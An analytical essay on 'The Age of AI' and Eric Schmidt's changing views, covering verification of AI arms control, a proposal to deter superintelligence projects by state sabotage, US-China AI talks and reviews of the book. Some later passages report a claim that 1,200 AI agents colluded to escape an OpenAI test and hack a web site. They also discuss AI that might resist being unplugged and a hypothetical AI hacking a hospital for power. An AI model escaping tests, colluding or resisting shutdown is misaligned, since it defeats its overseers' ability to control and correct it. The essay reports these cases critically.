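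Knowing where chips are does not reveal what they are used for. The same data centre can switch from running a customer-service chatbot to helping design a weapon within a day. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so a limit that works one year may be too loose the next. And a small model that steers a drone may need very little computing power. Chip counts are therefore most useful for an agreement on the largest training projects, and much less useful for one on military AI in general.

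Cold War treaties, however, were also hard to verify. A satellite could see a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carried. Negotiators made progress by first limiting launchers, which they could count, even though launchers were an imperfect measure of what they feared. "The Age of AI" is right that software is harder to verify than missiles, but it too readily treats AI as only software.

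American policy already treats chips as something a government can control. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department also moved against Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss the ones these companies use elsewhere. Export controls may slow a rival, but they are not arms control, since they place no limit on the country that imposes them. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, which Washington would find harder to track.

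### From a summit to sabotage

By 2023, Kissinger thought there was less time to restrain AI. He and Allison argued that restraints had to come before countries built AI into their security systems and before machines began to set their own objectives, which they said some experts expected within five years. They wanted US companies to stress-test new models for extreme risks and a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards. They also wanted President Biden and Xi Jinping to meet privately and then take advice from a group of American and Chinese scientists. In the longer run, they proposed an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

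They dismissed a six-month pause, the abolition of AI and control by a global body, arguing that each would require leading states to give up sovereignty. No great power, they wrote, had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. But Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser and the United States suspected that the Soviet Union had them. Nixon could do this because he had nuclear weapons and his military saw little use for biological ones. This suggests that great powers give up weapons they think they can do without, and few governments now think they can do without AI.

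Hendrycks and colleagues moved from negotiation towards deterrence. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it might dominate all the others or, if it lost control of it, destroy them. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage any project that seemed close to success. Knowing this, no state would try to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

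Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on developers, then moves to hidden tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes, and finally broader hostilities. They think a state could not easily protect itself, because burying a large data centre would cost far more and take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. They recommend that states put data centres far from cities, make their readiness to retaliate clear, and let rivals inspect projects so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

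I̶n̶ practice, sabotage is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence.

A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a dangerous AI project would look much like an ordinary one until a late stage, and a saboteur has to act before it succeeds. The plan also depends on nobody misreading an attack, yet it recommends attacks that leave few signs and look like the normal failures of a training run. A country whose training run fails for innocent reasons might blame its rival. The Stuxnet malware, which the paper cites as a precedent, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and delayed the country's nuclear programme but didn't end it.

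Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. But if inspectors could distinguish a project to build superintelligence from a consumer service well enough to prevent a mistaken attack, they could probably also verify a limited treaty on the largest projects. Deterrence by sabotage still faces the verification problem the 2021 book identified, and it makes errors more dangerous.

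### What governments have done

Governments have gone furthest on human control of nuclear weapons, where a promise requires them to give up the least. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons and promised an independent review of the safety and security of its nuclear systems. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country gave the other a way to verify compliance. These steps match two of the book's proposals, although the commission and others had made similar ones.

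The US-China talks on AI have been less steady. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, much as Kissinger and Allison had urged, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed to a new round at a Beijing summit in May 2026. Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

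*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference mostly reflects President Trump's preferred wording, but it is odd for talks meant to prevent misunderstanding to start under two names.

Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A hotline could still give the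 two sides more time in a crisis, as Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wanted, but only if someone with the authority to act answers it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But according to AsiaOne, he described the agreement in two ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second would let a general approve a campaign and leave every target in it to machines.

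Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

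Two days later, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States rejected calls for a binding agreement around the time the book came out, so its consent to drafting any rules is a change. But the conference left open whether the text will have legal force. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

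## Whether the book was a warning, and how far Schmidt had moved

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wanted governments both to restrain AI and to keep building it, and reviewers disagreed about which mattered more to the three men. Some read *The Age of AI* as a warning from people with unusual authority, while others read it as a case for AI and the companies that sell it.

One of Schmidt's answers supports both readings. At the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021, Marc Rotenberg asked how American policy could advance democratic values in AI. Schmidt replied that economists, philosophers, biologists and anthropologists had to join the discussion and understand that "we're playing with fire". He then said he had publicly ridiculed the European Union's draft AI law, and repeated that it would effectively kill Europe's AI industry.

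### The book as a warning

Schmidt also said at the event that the race to build AGI, which he expected in about fifteen years, might produce "very, very scary" supercomputers and something like another nuclear arms race. He said Kissinger's generation had worked out its nuclear doctrines only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he wanted the discussion about AI to happen before a tragedy.

In his starkest example, a computer correctly calculates that winning a war requires letting the enemy sink an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard. Schmidt said that a human would almost certainly refuse and that the computer would "absolutely" do it. He overestimated how reluctant humans are to make such sacrifices. In May 1940 the British government ordered its garrison at Calais to fight on without evacuation, to help the army escape from Dunkirk. Unlike a computer, a human commander knows what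 such an order will do to the people sacrificed and has to answer for it.

Kissinger returned to his 2018 worry that small deviations build up. He said that even a machine that shared people's objectives could be far from their purpose after five years.

Several reviewers read the book as a warning. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, wrote for Project Syndicate that it "comes with a warning" about the primacy of human reason. The Economist's review, *Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt take on AI* (2021), called the book "a salutary warning" to handle the technology with care and build institutions to control it. Thornhill's Financial Times review, *The Age of AI and Our Human Future* (2021), recommended the security chapter to anyone trying to make sense of geopolitics. He compared the dangers the chapter describes to the "flash crashes" that people blame on badly designed trading programs,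 but with cyber weapons instead of shares. He was most unsettled that such experts were far better at raising uncomfortable questions than at answering them.

### The book as a case for building AI

The Economist's reviewer also reported that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher want America to develop military AI so that the technology is not left to countries that do not share its values. This argument is stronger the more dangerous AI would be in a rival's hands, so a warning about that danger can also support building military AI.

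Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, in The American Prospect, thought this was the point of the book. They noted that Schmidt had spent a decade encouraging military and intelligence agencies to invest in big technology companies' products. Huttenlocher's college began with a $350 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, a co-founder of the investment group Blackstone. Doug Henwood wrote in The Nation that Schmidt still owned about 1% of Google's stock, then worth well over $10 billion. These interests are a good reason to look at what the book leaves out, though they do not make the authors wrong.

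Whittaker and Suchman wrote that the book largely leaves out race, gender and labour, as well as the harm large AI systems do to the climate and the use of AI to control workers at Uber and Amazon. "The Age of AI" praises the Dutch East India Company's stock exchange as an early network effect but does not mention the company's part in the slave trade. Readers don't have to share Whittaker and Suchman's politics to object to such omissions, since The Economist's reviewer, who liked the book, made a similar criticism. The reviewer found no discussion of the camps where China has imprisoned Uyghurs with the help of technology, and called the chapter on technology companies "mealy-mouthed".

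Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher discuss bias, but Rotenberg complained in Issues in Science and Technology that they play it down. They point out that technology without AI can be biased too, citing a medical device that overestimates blood oxygen in people with dark skin, and add that "bias besets all aspects of society". That is true, but AI learns from society's records, so it can repeat the bias in them on a much larger scale.

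Whittaker and Suchman's accusation of "product placement" for Google is weaker. They list eight Google examples, including AlphaZero, Google Translate and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, while Facebook and Microsoft appear with flawed content moderation and the racist chatbot Tay. But two of the three systems the book's argument relies on came from elsewhere: halicin from researchers at MIT and other institutions, and GPT-3 from OpenAI. Any survey of AI in 2021 would also have included a lot of Google's research. Rotenberg found better evidence of partiality in the book's claim that internet search serves the user's interests, since Google earns most of its money from advertisers.

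The critics' strongest point concerns the draft European law on AI. According to Rotenberg, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher acknowledge the EU's effort and allow that some restrictions may be necessary. But Schmidt had attacked the draft, most notably for trying to make AI transparent. His objection is hard to reconcile with the concern throughout the book that nobody understands AI, since the law would make companies explain it.

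Rotenberg exaggerated when he wrote that Kissinger's 2018 alarm about AI making faster and bigger mistakes than people was "nowhere to be found" in the book. The security chapter is largely about such mistakes, and Rotenberg concedes that the authors warn about disinformation. Henwood judged the charge "not entirely accurate" but "mostly true", which still seems generous to Rotenberg. Kissinger also stood by his 2018 remedy, telling the Council that leading figures should meet to study AI's consequences.

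Other reviewers were unimpressed. Roose (2021) called the book "fairly forgettable" in *A Robot Wrote This Book Review*, for The New York Times, and Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I* (2021) called it a "stolid and unimaginative primer".

### What the authors called inevitable

The sharpest dispute was over the book's claim that people can steer AI's advance but not stop it. Whittaker and Suchman quote its argument that nobody can "uninvent" AI and that attempts to halt it would "merely cede the future" to people with more courage. They reply that AI is not inevitable, and that companies whose growth depends on it need the public to believe that it is. Roose, however, praised the book for avoiding "A.I. fatalism", because it says that "humans still control" AI and can "shape it with our values". The book's conclusion, as The Economist's reviewer quotes it, is compatible with both readings: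 "While the advancement of AI may be inevitable, its ultimate destination is not."

The reviewers disagree partly because they are considering different decisions. One is whether the whole world could stop developing AI. The book's case against stopping alone does not show that a joint halt is impossible. Nobody can uninvent the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, yet governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. That was easier than halting AI would be, because industry could develop substitutes and the chemicals did not give countries a military advantage.

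The other decision is whether to use AI for a particular purpose, and here the claim of inevitability is wrong. A city can ban its police from using facial recognition without ceding the future to China. Whittaker and Suchman were mostly defending choices of this kind, such as bans on facial recognition and worker surveillance.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher blur the two when they write that failing to use AI where it outperforms people may come to look "perverse or even negligent". Rotenberg and Henwood both object to that passage, but Rotenberg's quotation omits the qualification "at least as an adjunct to humans". The full passage makes a milder claim. A doctor who never consults a better diagnostic program may look negligent, but she does not have to obey it.

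### AGI, loss of control and extinction

*The Age of AI* claims less about AGI than Schmidt did in public. He told the Council that the three authors did not know when a dangerous race to build it might occur, so "we simply say this is a possibility". In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, an interview about the book, he said they speculate that AI will come near human intelligence "within a few decades". He said the estimate of fifteen years was his own. The three also decided not to explore whether such machines would be conscious.

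The loss of control they describe is mostly people handing decisions over or no longer having time to make them. In war, an attack may come too fast for anyone to deliberate. In ordinary life, a company sets its software to maximize engagement, and the software learns that outrage keeps people engaged. Schmidt used this example at the Council to show how an AI can do what its owners asked and still produce something nobody wanted. Roose agreed that such everyday systems were a much bigger near-term danger than killer robots.

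People who fear an AI takeover usually have in mind a system that pursues its own aim and resists anyone who tries to stop it. Kissinger's remark about small deviations comes close to this, but he did not suggest that the machine would resist correction. The reviewers do not report any claim in the book that AI might wipe out humanity. Kissinger did tell the Council that the United States and China could "destroy civilization as we know it", but he meant through conflict with each other. The book is a warning about war and dependence, not an early statement of the case that AI itself could kill everyone.

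### Schmidt's views from 2016 to 2026

The book has three authors, and readers cannot tell from it which of them held which view. Thornhill could only presume that Kissinger had written the security chapter, and Roose could not tell how much Huttenlocher had written. Henwood attributes the gloom to Kissinger and the belief in inevitability to Schmidt and Huttenlocher. That fits their reputations, but in 2023 Kissinger argued, without either of them, that no great power had ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use. Schmidt's talks and interviews are better evidence of how far he had moved.

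| | 2016 | 2021 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome he names | AI in the hands of dictators; doomsday only as a hypothetical | A computer starts a war by mistake; a race for AGI like the nuclear one | AI helps to kill very many people; AI improves itself beyond human understanding |
| When | Long term | AGI in about 15 years; no date for an accidental war | "Reasonably soon" (2023); within five years (2024); within four years (2025) |
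| Can progress be stopped? | He does not raise the question | No, and the United States should reach AGI first | People can unplug a dangerous system, but he proposes no general halt |
| Remedy | Open development, safety research, ways to interrupt AI | Talks between rivals, human control, advice from many disciplines | Limits on self-improvement, safeguards on open models, AI that checks AI, notice to rivals, an off switch |

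Schmidt's dates changed most, which matters because his calm about AI in 2016 had rested largely on timing. He admitted to GZERO Media that he had been "very naïve" about the internet ten years earlier, because he had not foreseen that governments would use it to interfere in elections or that algorithms would make it addictive. That admission did not extend to the fears of AI that he had dismissed.

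Schmidt's language became much stronger in May 2023, at a Wall Street Journal conference in London. He said his concern was "actually existential", which he defined as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", according to NDTV. The usual definition is stricter and requires human extinction or a permanent collapse. He expected that AI would "reasonably soon" be able to find software flaws unknown to the software's makers, or discover "new kinds of biology". He called this "fiction today" and offered no solution. In Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023), he left the matter as "a broader question for society".

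In a May 2024 interview with Noema, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Schmidt suggested that the United States and China tell each other before training anything completely new, much as nuclear powers track and acknowledge missile launches. He expected that people would need AI to check AI, because nobody would know which questions to ask a model that had discovered something new. He thought the most powerful computers would end up on army bases, guarded by barbed wire and machine guns.

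In the same interview he reversed his position on openness. In 2016 he had relied on open code to let the best minds everywhere improve AI. By 2024 he was "much more concerned about the proliferation of open source" than about China's access to chips, because anyone can download an open model, including the governments of Russia, Iran and North Korea. The two cases differ somewhat, since Google's 2016 toolkit helped people build AI and an open model is a finished system, but he had still given up his main safeguard.

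*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. He and Schmidt wrote it with Craig Mundie, a former research and strategy chief at Microsoft. According to Kirkus Reviews, much of the book concerns AI in government. A machine that always made the correct choice might appeal to autocrats, while other leaders and citizens might object to surrendering their free will to it. Another long section covers the problems of a life of pure leisure, which would arise only if AI worked out very well. Schmidt was similarly divided when he promoted the book. He told students at Princeton University (2024) that AI's opportunities and challenges were both "inconceivably large", and he said in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024) that we were not ready.

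In 2025 Schmidt narrowed his concern to AI that learns on its own. At a Harvard forum he predicted that such AI would arrive within four years and called for limits on it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He also co-wrote the paper that proposed deterring superintelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. That plan assumes governments can stop at least some AI projects, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 claim by Schmidt, Kissinger and Huttenlocher that the AI revolution was "unstoppable".

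### The "unplug it" remark

In September 2026, news sites reported a remark from Schmidt's 2024 Noema interview, that people should unplug AI once they can no longer understand it. *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Bosnian report on dnevnik.ba based on the Times of India, presented it as advice that came just as researchers at the leading laboratories were speaking out about the dangers. A week earlier, Gardels's *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026) had reprinted the remark and said that it was more than two years old.

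The wording had also become firmer. In the text Noema published in 2024, Schmidt asks, "What should we do? Pull the plug?" In Gardels's version, which accompanies a video clip, Schmidt says we should pull it.

Schmidt had used the idea even earlier. A post by Nikola on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes him at Harvard, where he imagined computers talking to each other in a language people can't understand and said, "We're going to unplug them all." The post is undated, but the talk is probably the one Harvard Gazette (2023) reported in October 2023, which would make the remark almost three years old when it was reported again as news. In December 2024 he told ABC News that "we need to seriously think about unplugging" a system that can improve itself, according to Fortune (2024). He gave the same answer for AI agents that invent their own language in a 2025 TED talk, transcribed by Coconote.

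Schmidt and Thrun had already mentioned research on interrupting AI systems in 2016, during Schmidt's optimistic years. He later began describing situations in which people might have to interrupt them.

His own example shows why that could be difficult. In the Harvard talk, a computer works out that it needs more electricity and hacks into a hospital to take it. A machine that could do that might also interfere with anyone who tried to unplug it. An open model couldn't be unplugged in one place, because copies would run on computers all over the world. And a company in a close race would have a strong reason to delay unplugging its model.

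Gardels thought the time for this decision had come. He wrote that 1,200 AI agents had colluded to escape a controlled test at OpenAI and hack a site on the open web. Collusion alone does not meet Schmidt's condition, which was that people could no longer understand what the agents were doing. It does count against another of his 2024 claims, that "all that will be fine" as long as the companies were well-run Western ones with shareholders and exposure to lawsuits. That same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress, and the heads of several rivals endorsed the idea in principle.

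### Jobs and marketing

Schmidt also changed his mind about work. At the conference where he spoke of existential risk, he played down the threat to jobs by pointing to falling birth rates, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2026 he signed *We Must Act Now*. The statement warns of "large-scale job displacement" and a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Sunil's *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (2026). More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

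The statement is about the economy and does not mention extinction. It lists major gains in living standards as a possible result, and asks economists, governments and companies to prepare for powerful AI without asking anyone to slow it down. Schmidt could therefore sign it and still believe that AI would keep advancing.

He still held that view in October. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026) summarizes an interview with the managers of Norway's sovereign wealth fund in which he said that companies and states unable to keep up would be left behind. That month he also predicted that AI could eliminate thousands of jobs held by "glue people", who coordinate others' work (Fore, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, 2026).

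In November 2026, after the US elections had shown growing hostility to AI and its data centres, Schmidt blamed the industry's messaging. "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits," he said in an interview quoted in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. He complained that the industry talked about "all the negatives", though he had described several of them himself over the previous three years. TechRadar's Eric Hal Schwartz replied that millions of people had used ChatGPT and Gemini, and could appreciate the benefits and still be unhappy. Schmidt no longer told people, as he had in 2014, that their fears were misguided, but he attributed their opposition to poor marketing, even though some of them understood the product and did not want a data centre nearby.
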